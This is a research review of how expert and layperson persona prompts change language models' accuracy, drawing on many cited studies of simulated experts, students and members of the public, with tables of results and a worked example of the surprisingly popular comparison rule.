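The accuracy gap between expert and layperson personas combines any gain from the expert persona with any loss from the layperson persona. For o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, the expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, so any gap is probably mostly due to the layperson persona lowering it. A researcher who ran only the two personas, with no baseline, could easily conclude that the expert persona had helped.

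If the expert persona answers just as the model would without a persona, then siding with the expert whenever it disagrees with the lay persona gives the same answers as using no persona, and running the lay persona only adds computation.

With a rule that compares shares of answers, such as the surprisingly popular rule, a lay persona could still be useful even if the expert persona adds nothing, but only if the lay persona makes the right kind of mistake. The numbers below are invented. The expert persona gives the right answer, B, 30% of the time and a popular wrong answer, A, 60% of the time. One lay persona is careless, answering like the expert 60% of the time and picking at random otherwise. The other gives the popular wrong answer even more often than the expert does.

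| Option | Expert | Careless lay persona | Gap | Misled lay persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (popular, wrong) | 60% | 46% | +14 | 80% | −20 |
| B (right) | 30% | 28% | +2 | 10% | +20 |
| C | 5% | 13% | −8 | 5% | 0 |
| D | 5% | 13% | −8 | 5% | 0 |

With the misled persona, the comparison picks B. With the careless one, it picks A, and this isn't an accident of the numbers. If a lay persona picks at random among k options a fraction d of the time, and otherwise answers like the expert, the gap for an option that the expert gives with share p is

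gap = d × (p − 1/k)

This is always largest for the expert's most common answer, so if the lay persona's errors are random, the comparison returns the majority answer it was supposed to correct. The two lay personas in the table are right 28% and 10% of the time, but the more accurate one is useless for this comparison. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a lay persona's errors are random.

Asking a model to play a weaker student does not reliably lower its accuracy. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues had 21 models answer medical licensing, English reading and SAT questions as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. When GPT-4o played a weak student, its accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.0% on the medical questions and fell from 90.0% to 89.3% on English reading. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not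 Enough* (2026), six models playing fifth-graders all scored above 95% on a reading test where real pupils averaged 69%.

Difficulty probably explains part of the difference from the Wharton results. The stronger models get most of these exam questions right, and a mild instruction to perform poorly may well not change an answer the model is sure of. Many answers on GPQA Diamond are less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question 100 times, it was right every time on about 30% of the questions and more than half the time on about 47%. The wording also matters, since a prompt about a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese more or less tells the model to make mistakes. If difficulty is the main reason, a gap between expert and lay personas would tend to show where the model is unsure, which is not the same as where the public is wrong.

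A model that gives a worse answer may still have access to what it knows. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) found that a chess model set to beginner level still represented threats and other chess concepts about as well as at expert level. On positions where the model had blundered, retraining only its last layer raised its rate of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%.

### What average accuracy hides

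The results so far are averages, and an average can stay flat while many individual answers change. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that if you repeat a hard question 25 or 30 times, "you only get the right answer a few times". On one of these minority-correct questions, an expert persona might raise the number of right answers from 3 in 25 attempts to 14. If it also lowered the number from 14 to 3 on another question, the average would not change.

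Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) counted changes of this kind in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*. A model first named a suitable job for each question, such as mathematician, then answered once in that role and once without it. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of questions the persona got right among those where exactly one of the two answers was right.

| Task | Persona turned wrong to right | Persona turned right to wrong | Persona right when only one was |
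|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 15.75% | 13.78% | 53% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 12.31% | 10.31% | 54% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 18.13% | 12.93% | 58% |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 4.00% | 18.00% | 18% |

On the 254 algebra problems, the persona corrected 40 wrong answers but made 35 right answers wrong, a net gain of five. Someone who chose the persona's answer whenever the two answers differed would have done only slightly better than choosing between them at random, and on the coin-tracking task they would have done much worse.

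Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating each question many times helps separate the prompt's effect from this noise. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times as a polite request and 100 times as an order ("I order you to answer"). Accuracy over the whole benchmark was about the same for both wordings, but on one question it was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. These are the largest differences among 198 questions, so they overstate what is typical, but they are far too large to be due to chance.

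A large, repeatable improvement on a single question doesn't show that an expert persona has brought out expert knowledge, because a trivial change of wording, such as making the prompt more polite, can produce the same improvement without adding any information about physics. A fair test would check whether the expert persona recovers more correct minority answers than an irrelevant rewording does.

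Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, found similar instability when they kept the persona fixed and varied the prompt format and temperature. They ran 41 personas on about 5,000 questions in 48 settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy differed by only about one point between settings. Yet of the questions a persona got right in at least one setting, it got only 42% right in all 48. This measure is strict, since a single miss disqualifies a question, but it shows that average accuracy can stay steady while the set of questions a model gets right changes a lot. That set also changed a lot when they varied the persona instead.

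Basil and colleagues say that personas can also have dramatic effects on individual questions, but their lab's online summary gives no counts for each question. To test whether expert personas help with minority-correct questions, one would take the questions that the baseline answered correctly in only a few of its 25 attempts and count how often the expert persona answered them correctly. One would also need a fresh set of baseline answers for comparison, because questions chosen because the baseline did badly will tend to show better results on any second run, with or without a persona.

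Besides measuring differences from the baseline, the lab checked whether a model answered a question correctly every time, nearly every time, or in a simple majority of attempts. In the Philadelphia example, the geographer and the public persona would both fail all three of these standards, even though comparing shares picks the correct answer.

Zheng and colleagues' study suggests that such rescues would be hard to use. When they picked the best of the 162 personas for each question with hindsight, accuracy rose significantly, but with that many attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by chance. They then tried to choose the persona in advance, for instance by picking the one most similar to the question or by training a classifier on questions with known answers. Most of these methods did only marginally better than choosing a persona at random, and for the Qwen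 model they did worse.

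## When an expert persona changes accuracy

In published results, expert personas have raised accuracy by as much as about 60 percentage points and lowered it by more than 50. Much of this variation depends on whether the model reasoned before answering and how the researchers extracted the answer from its output. How well the persona matches the subject explains surprisingly little of it.

### Early reports of gains

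In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a role before each question in twelve reasoning benchmarks. They set up the role through an exchange in which, for example, the user told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and the user was a student, and the model accepted the role in a few sentences. The researchers sampled several acceptances and put the one they found most immersive before every question.

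Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve benchmarks and barely changed on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. Seven of the twelve are listed below.

| Task | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
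| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| Short arithmetic stories (SVAMP) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 66.0% | 65.8% | 67.0% |

On the letter, coin and object tasks, ChatGPT did not reason step by step unless the prompt led it to. Adding a role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on these tasks, compared with 3 points on the nine benchmarks where the model already reasoned that way. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. The role in the coin task involved little expertise, since the model played the coin. A plain instruction to think step by step did better than the role on both the coin and object tasks.

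The gains in the two arithmetic rows are harder to dismiss, because the role added eight to ten points while the plain instruction added one or less. The role therefore had an effect that the instruction didn't, though that effect could be more careful working. On StrategyQA, which depends more on recalling facts, the role added one point. The coin result also didn't carry over to Kim, Yang and Jung's personas, which made far more right answers wrong on that task than wrong answers right.

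In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models a much wider range of personas. Their 162 personas (not the same 162 that Zheng and colleagues used) included occupations, religions, ideologies and political figures. They also tested thirty wordings of "helpful assistant" to see how much accuracy varies when only the phrasing changes.

Accuracy varied much more between the personas than between the thirty wordings, so changing the persona has more effect than just rewording the prompt. But the differences often had nothing to do with expertise. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 did best as an asexual person and worst as a person with a fascist ideology, 38.56 points lower. The atheist persona was among the ten most accurate on TruthfulQA in all seven models. Perhaps a character who doubts religious doctrine also doubts superstitions, which would help on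 questions about misconceptions without adding any knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy varied much less, with 4.58 points between its best and worst personas when averaged over three benchmarks.

For expert personas, Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked every prompt by its average accuracy on MMLU questions across the models, with 1 as the best rank.

| Subject | No persona | Average matching expert | Best matching expert | Average matching expert on all of MMLU |
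|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (2 personas) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Computer science (3) | 22 | 23 | 5 | 60 |
| Psychology (1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health (11) | 1 | 59 | 4 | 91 |

The best expert persona beat the prompt without a persona in three of the four subjects, but picking the best one requires knowing the scores first. The average expert beat the prompt without a persona only in psychology, where there was just one expert. Experts also ranked much lower outside their own subject, so anyone using them on a mixed list of questions would have to identify each question's field first.

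### When a name matters as much as expertise

Luz de Araujo and Roth then worked with two other researchers on *Principled Personas*, which sets three requirements for personas on tasks with right answers:

1. An expert in the task's field should do at least as well as the model does without a persona.
2. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, should make no difference.
3. More relevant expertise, or more education, should bring higher accuracy.

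The researchers tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. Expert personas met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but a persona that leaves accuracy unchanged also meets it. Averaged over the nine models, fixed personas such as "expert in biology" didn't significantly change accuracy on about 76% of tasks, improved it on 16% and reduced it on 7%. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most, with gains on nine tasks and losses on three.

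To test the second requirement, they gave each model twelve names and six favorite colors, one at a time, and recorded the worst result in each group. Names or colors significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, in the worst case by almost 30 points. The worst of twelve results will often be low by luck, so these figures probably overstate the harm. But names and colors also had a negative estimated average effect on accuracy across all the models and tasks. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

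Details added to make a persona lifelike could distort a comparison between an expert and a member of the public. If the prompt gives the public persona a name, a hometown and a hobby, those details could lower its accuracy by themselves, and the gap would look like a mistake that the public commonly makes.

As expected, accuracy rose slightly when the persona's expertise was more relevant to the question. It increased by about 0.2 points with each step from an expert in an unrelated field to one in a related field to one in the exact field. Zheng and colleagues found the same total gain of 0.4 points with other models and personas. Narrowing the expertise, for instance from history to ancient history to Minoan civilization, added 0.8 points per step. Another model wrote the narrow descriptions after reading each question, so they may have worked as hints about the topic.

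The effects also differed by subject. Across the nine models, expert personas raised accuracy or left it unchanged in history, but lowered it or left it unchanged in physics and engineering. The physics and engineering results fit with "Playing Pretend", where science-expert personas didn't raise accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

In one attempt to remove the unwanted effects, the model answered without a persona and then revised its answer in character. This made the two largest models less sensitive to names and colors, but worsened the results of smaller ones. It also tended to weaken the differences that education and expertise should make, probably because the first answer anchored the second. This is a problem for a method that compares two personas, because it relies on those differences.

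### Losses on exam questions

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that expert personas make models worse at recalling facts and better at matching a requested style. The experiments used small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus one larger model that combines several expert networks. Personas came in three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens. In the main comparison on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the paragraph.

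The full results for five models show whether matching the persona to the subject helped. The two R1 models were trained further on output from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length.

| Model | No persona | Average of all 12 personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
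| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

All five models lost accuracy with the matched persona. The matched persona scored within three points of the average persona, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so most of the loss seems to come from using a persona at all.

Some of the "matched" personas weren't experts. The researchers used a science expert and a humanities expert, but for MMLU's social sciences and miscellaneous subjects they used a description of a helpful assistant. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy stayed at 68.3% in science and 63.6% in the humanities with the expert personas, so its entire loss came from the subjects where it was given the helpful assistant description.

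Llama-3.1-8B did lose accuracy with real expert personas, falling from 58.9% to 45.1% in science. Its largest drop came with the helpful assistant persona, from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, where random guessing would give 25%. Trouble reading the model's answers can't explain this, because the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. A score below chance suggests that the prompt pushed the model towards particular letters rather than erasing its knowledge of the social sciences. The same persona lowered accuracy in the miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

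The gains came mostly from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, with another language model grading the replies from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the grade by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for math. Many of these changes could be noise, because each category has only ten requests and the margin of error on its grade is often around half a point. A persona described as a safety monitor had a clearer effect, raising the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

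The science persona did not improve accuracy on MMLU's science questions for any of the five models. According to the paper, it added no facts but led to a more structured answer that suited the grading model. Any method that treats an expert persona's answer as better informed runs the risk that the answer is only better presented.

The paper suggests that a persona may put the model into an instruction-following mode, learned in post-training, that interferes with recalling facts from the first stage of training. Longer personas reduced accuracy more, and models with more training in following system prompts tended to lose more accuracy. Both findings fit this explanation, but neither shows the interference directly.

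Another difference may explain why Kong and colleagues found gains where this study found losses. In this study's MMLU test, the researchers read off the probabilities of the four answer letters straight after the question, so the model could not reason before answering. If a role helps mainly by prompting more careful reasoning, this kind of test would measure the role's harm to accuracy but not its benefit.

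The paper's remedy, called PRISM, uses a persona only where it seems to help. It has five steps:

1. The model writes requests that would suit each persona.
2. It answers each request with the persona and without it.
3. The same model compares the two answers twice, with the order swapped, and the persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. A small classifier, or gate, learns from these verdicts to predict which requests benefit.
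5. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, learns to produce the winning answers without the persona prompt.

When a new request arrives, the gate switches the adapter on or off. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average MT-Bench grade rose from 7.56 to 7.76 and MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. PRISM preserved accuracy on exam questions largely because the gate used the adapter on only about 6% of them, compared with 73% to 78% of the requests in the safety tests.

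PRISM would probably not help find correct minority answers. The gate learns from the model's own preferences, which are not checked against the correct answers. If the model wrongly treats Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, it will tend to pick that answer, whichever persona gave it.

### Roles combined with step-by-step reasoning

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, used a prompt that told the model it was an expert in some role and should use that knowledge to "think step-by-step before answering". They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks of arithmetic, commonsense and reading comprehension.

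The researchers chose roles in two ways. In the first, they used a list of eight: mathematician, physicist, physician, scientist, literacy specialist, engineer, software developer and polymath. Each open model picked from the list 100 times, and the researchers used its two most frequent choices. Three smaller GPT models tried all eight roles, and the results from one of them guided the choice for the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the second, each model named any role it liked, again 100 times. The role text went before the question, after it, or was split into two parts, one on each side.

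Khan and colleagues report that roles beat the better of two baselines in about two-thirds of cases, by as much as 44 points. But their main results show only the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark. The complete results for the 254 algebra problems in AQuA look different. The figures below for individual roles are averages over the three positions.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini |
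|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 83.1% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 85.0% | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Mathematician | 79.9% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Physician | 82.0% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Literacy specialist | 85.4% | 69.9% | 78.5% |
| Average of all 24 combinations | 81.5% | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| Best of all 24 combinations | 86.2% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

For GPT-4.1-nano, only one of the 24 combinations, the physician role placed before the question, beat the prompt without a role. The main results therefore show a two-point gain for this model, even though it lost nine points with the average combination. GPT-4o-mini benefited from most roles, but not from the mathematician. On algebra problems, all three models did worse as a mathematician than as a literacy specialist or with no role.

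Khan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the mathematician works best for arithmetic. They counted how often each role beat the baselines, but most of the open models had picked the mathematician for these tasks, so it had more chances to do so. They also found that replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered every score. But they tried this only on each model's best combination, and almost any change to a prompt chosen for its high score will tend to look harmful.

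The position of the role in the prompt could affect accuracy more than the choice of role. Prompted as a literacy specialist, GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% on AQuA when the role came before the question, 69.3% when it came after and 61.4% when it was split. GPT-4o-mini's score in the same role varied by less than one point across positions. No position was best for every model and task.

GPT-4o had the widest range of any GPT model on AQuA, from 40.6% as a physician with the role after the question to 80.3% as a physicist with the role before it. The paper doesn't discuss the low score, but an unfinished run seems the most likely cause. GPT-4o scored 79.1% as a physician with the role before the question, and the result listed right after the low score is missing. Other implausibly low scores also come just before a missing result, including 7.15% for GPT-4o on a reading test and 0.61% for Qwen2.5-14B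 on grade-school arithmetic. Without the 40.6% score, GPT-4o's range is 65% to 80%, with the mathematician role lowest.

The answer format probably explains the 44-point gain. The scoring program looked for the first text that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, and marked a reply wrong if it found none. A reply that opened with "A train leaves the station" might count as choosing A. Gemma3-12B scored 23.2% on AQuA when told to think step by step, little better than guessing among five options, and 67.3% with its best role. Yet without any role it scored about 86% on both grade-school arithmetic and the algebra problems of another benchmark. The prompt for those algebra problems specified the answer format, and the best role added less than one point. Gemma3-12B could evidently already do algebra, and the role most likely made its answers easier for the program to read.

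One of the largest losses came mostly from the instruction to reason. On OpenBookQA, a set of commonsense questions, Gemma2-9B scored 88.6% with a plain prompt and 88.8% with only a role. Its score fell to 47.6% with only the instruction, and to 36.8% with both the instruction and its best role from the list.

### Simulated security experts

A persona might also fail by making a model sound like an expert without reproducing real experts' views. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human professionals from security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization for cyberattacks. Six professionals answered a survey about their use of AI. Six models then answered as each of those people, given details such as job, industry and size of organization, and repeated this ten times.

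The simulated individuals were only partly consistent between runs, and they resembled the real professionals very little. Many similarity scores were zero. The models tended towards moderate answers and general best practice, even when the personas differed. The comparison is hard because the six professionals disagreed among themselves, and a model has no access to the number of alerts a particular hospital receives.

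Models gave much more consistent answers across repeated runs when Giarimpampa and colleagues asked them to estimate the answers of a whole group. The researchers compared these estimates with a published survey of 20 practitioners and with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. Each model gave nearly the same distribution of answers every time, but the distributions differed from the human ones and didn't follow the changes from year to year. For the survey of 20 practitioners, the models matched the general shape of the answers but gave too much weight to rare ones.

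These questions are about opinion and practice, so they don't measure accuracy. But the answers show that an expert persona can be consistent without reflecting what experts think. Getting the same answer in 25 runs is therefore weak evidence that a specialist would agree.

### Does the persona bring out hidden knowledge?

An expert persona sometimes makes a model more accurate on reasoning tasks, as it did for ChatGPT on algebra in 2023. If the persona worked by bringing out specialist knowledge, the choice of specialist should matter a good deal. But that choice changed accuracy by only 0.4 points in *Principled Personas* and made no consistent difference on MMLU, and on AQuA the literacy specialist persona scored higher than the mathematician.

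Factual recall is a more direct test of whether a persona brings out knowledge. On 1,000 trivia questions, Khan and colleagues' best role from the list beat the plain step-by-step instruction by 0.1 to 2.1 points in the five GPT models. Even these small margins are biased in the role's favor, because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores.

The accuracy studies don't rule out a benefit on minority-correct questions, because none of them analyzed those questions separately. Most of them (Kong and colleagues, Luz de Araujo and Roth, *Principled Personas*, and Khan and colleagues) also took a single answer per question with random sampling switched off. If an expert persona made the correct answer more likely but a popular error remained the model's top answer, their accuracy figures would not change.

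The MMLU test in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* came closest to measuring whether a persona recovers correct minority answers. The test computed the probability of every option with and without a persona, but the paper reports only how often the most probable option was right. The same probabilities could show whether a matched expert persona makes the right answer more probable on questions where the model's first choice is wrong, and whether it does so more than an unrelated persona of the same length.

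## Asking a model to answer as an ordinary person

A layperson persona is useful only if it makes the mistakes that real people make. "Playing Pretend" found that the persona's effect varied by model, but didn't compare the persona's answers with those of actual laypeople. Researchers who have made this comparison mostly simulated schoolchildren, for tutoring software and teacher training. There is much less evidence on adults, and very little of it concerns popular misconceptions.

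### Simulated crowds that know the exact answer

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) made an early comparison with adults in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They took five general-knowledge questions from a study of 52 people and added five new ones. Their prompt described a named person, such as Ms. Huang, who had to answer without consulting any sources and make her best guess if unsure, and the model filled in her answer. They created 1,500 simulated participants by varying the title and surname.

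The table shows the median answer to the five questions that people had also answered. The number in brackets is the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers.

| Question | Right answer | People | GPT-3 base model | Late GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
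| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

Most of the participants simulated by the late GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave similar results, although GPT-4 rounded the speed of light.

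On the Mars question, people's median answer was 365 days, the length of a year on Earth. The persona method should expose popular errors like this one, but a model that gives the correct answer of 687 days while playing a member of the public would hide it.

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was responsible, since it teaches models to be truthful. The base model's answers in the table vary widely, which fits that explanation. But OpenAI had not published enough about how these models differ to confirm it or rule it out.

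*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should simulate people with base models. Kang, Wright and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The post-trained versions gave much higher probabilities to their own replies than to human replies, while the base models gave similar probabilities to both. This agrees with Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models are better at answering opinion questions in character.

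Neither result shows that a base model makes the same factual mistakes as people. In the table, the base model's median answer for 100 °C in Fahrenheit was 100, which repeats the number in the question, while people's median was 200. The base model's answers are about as scattered as people's, but it seems to have made a different mistake on this question.

### Playing a fifth-grader

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* makes a much larger comparison, using a reading test. Balog and Bakken collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six, on 750 questions about 156 texts. They asked six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, adding that the student "may not always answer correctly". The pupils averaged 68.7% correct, while the highest-scoring model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, averaged 98.5%.

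Balog and Bakken also compared the spread of individual scores. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the share of real pupils at each score, Q the share of simulated pupils, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the sum, over all scores, of P × log₂(P ÷ M). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose, for example, that 20% of real pupils score low, 60% score in the middle and 20% score high, while every simulated pupil scores high. The divergence is then about 0.61.

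Balog and Bakken split the real pupils into two groups by class and found a divergence of only 0.006 between them. The divergence between the six models and the real pupils ranged from 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing averaged only 37.8% correct but came closer to the pupils than any of the models, at 0.518, because its scores varied. The more capable GPT and Gemini models were further from the pupils than the smaller ones. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made little difference.

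Balog and Bakken then tried limiting what the model could use instead of only telling it to be a child. Their method has two steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it.
2. The researchers remove the text, and the model answers the questions from those facts alone.

In another version, the model sees the question first and picks two facts that seem relevant to it.

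The four-fact version cut the gap between Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and the pupils' average score from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1, and the divergence from 0.713 to 0.086. It also helped the other five models, though GPT-5.4 was still 12.9 points from the pupils' average.

This method works because the answers are in a text that the researchers can remove, which isn't possible for a fact that a model learned in training. A model playing a member of the public would still have access to "Harrisburg" when asked for the capital of Pennsylvania, however few notes it could keep.

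### Telling a model to do badly

A more direct approach is to tell the model to make mistakes. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 grade-school math problems, repeating each test three times. The prompt told the model to make realistic mistakes and described a middle school student who makes careless errors, second-guesses answers, counts on fingers and gets anxious about math. In early trials, a single sentence about below-average performance had not changed the output at all.

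In a further condition, the model reviewed its first answer, considered whether it suited the student, and revised it.

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
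| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

These models are all old now, but the same instructions affected them very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25 points and then another 47, while o1 lost none.

OpenAI o1 did change its style when playing a weak student. It sounded hesitant and often made a mistake, noticed it and went on to the right answer. GPT-4o graded the contrast between each model's weak and strong students from 1 to 3, and gave o1 an average of 2.7. A persona can therefore make a model sound convincingly unsure without changing its answers.

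When Senthil Kumar and colleagues added a racial background to the prompt, Claude's accuracy as the weak student rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%, depending on the background, even though the math problems and the description of the student's difficulties stayed the same. Adding lifelike details to the persona of an ordinary person could therefore reduce the mistakes that persona is meant to make.

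### Why a lower score is not enough

Claude's drop to 27% shows that some models can follow an instruction to fail, but not that they fail the way students do. Senthil Kumar and colleagues say that realistic student behavior was not their goal. A simulated public could be wrong as often as the real one but miss different questions, or give different wrong answers to the same questions.

Balog and Bakken tested this with two simple alternatives to their own method. In one, they told the model that it was a below-average reader who gets 65–70% of questions right. In the other, they took the original fifth-grader's answers and randomly changed right ones to wrong ones until the average matched the real pupils'. The results below are for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The last column shows the correlation between the numbers of real and simulated pupils who got each question right.

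| | Gap from pupils' average | Divergence of scores | Correlation in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Fifth-grader persona | 28.5 points | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 7.3 points | 0.106 | 0.34 |
| Random errors added | 0.1 points | 0.093 | 0.27 |
| Four facts from the text | 3.1 points | 0.086 | 0.30 |
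| Two facts chosen for the question | 23.8 points | 0.470 | 0.45 |

Adding errors at random matched the pupils' average score almost exactly and made the spread of scores far more realistic, but the errors were still not on the questions that pupils got wrong. The four-fact method has a similar weakness. Its scores look like the pupils' scores, but it barely improved the correlation between how hard each question was for the model and for the pupils.

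Random guessing did better than most of the simulated pupils on this measure, probably because questions where pupils had to tick every correct box are hard both to guess and to answer. None of the simulations came close to the 0.90 correlation between two groups of real pupils.

By contrast, the instruction to get 65–70% right had almost no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose gap from the pupils' average narrowed only from 27.9 points to 27.7.

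These figures record only whether each answer was right or wrong, not whether simulated pupils chose the same wrong options as real pupils. The persona method depends on this match, because random errors don't reveal a common mistake.

### When a written misconception doesn't hold

A researcher could instead write the mistake into the prompt. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies simulated children that teachers can practice with. Each child's profile lists what the child knows and which misconceptions the child should keep, so anything the model shows beyond the profile counts as competence leakage.

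The researchers examined 130 conversations in which human reviewers had already found at least one departure from the profile, so the study can't show how common departures are, only what form they take. Knowledge or procedures that the child shouldn't have accounted for 66.9% of departures in the subtraction scenario, 55.4% in the science scenario and 36.5% in the addition scenario. In another 8% to 12%, the child recognized a misconception or learned from the teacher when the profile didn't allow it.

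Xu and colleagues then recreated cases of leakage from the subtraction and science scenarios to see whether the leakage would happen again. The figures below are for GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original conversations.

| How the model received the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
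| After a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new version of the earlier conversation | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The persona method normally asks each question separately, which seems to be the safest of these arrangements. Even so, the leakage recurred in well over half of the subtraction cases, though the model had already failed once in each of them.

More capable models generally leaked less, although they were less realistic in the reading test. The tasks differ in how much the prompt specifies. A profile lists which mistakes to make, and a more capable model may be better at following it, whereas "Act like a fifth-grader" leaves the model to work out the mistakes. In conversations, GPT-5.5 leaked somewhat more with high reasoning effort than with none.

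Even a model that followed its profile perfectly would be of little use for finding popular errors. To write "this person believes that Philadelphia is the capital" into the prompt, a researcher must already know that people believe it, and the model's answer would only repeat that belief.

### Predicting a mistake instead of acting it out

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, ask the model to predict what a particular learner will do, rather than to be that learner. Their system works in four steps:

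1. It summarizes the learner's earlier answers in the third person and adds a matching background from a large collection of invented student profiles.
2. It predicts how the learner will handle the current question, including whether they will make a mistake, at which step and why.
3. Fixed rules turn this prediction into limits on the answer, such as "one concrete error at this step" or "no more than one sentence".
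4. The model writes the answer within those limits.

In one example question, a student walks 300 meters at 10 meters per minute and returns at 15. The trip takes 30 minutes out and 20 minutes back, so the average speed is 600 ÷ 50 = 12 meters per minute. HACHIMI-II predicted that a third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, while three role-playing methods all produced the correct answer, 12. The real pupil did get the question wrong, but the dataset doesn't record the pupil's answer.

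In one tutoring conversation, a real learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, forgetting to multiply the 4. HACHIMI-II predicted this answer, while four role-playing methods gave the correct one, 3n − 12.

The difference was largest on the natural sciences section of Brazil's national school exam. The table divides the students into thirds by their real scores. It shows the role-playing method that also received each student's history.

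| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Role-play | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| HACHIMI-II | 15% | 39% | 68% |
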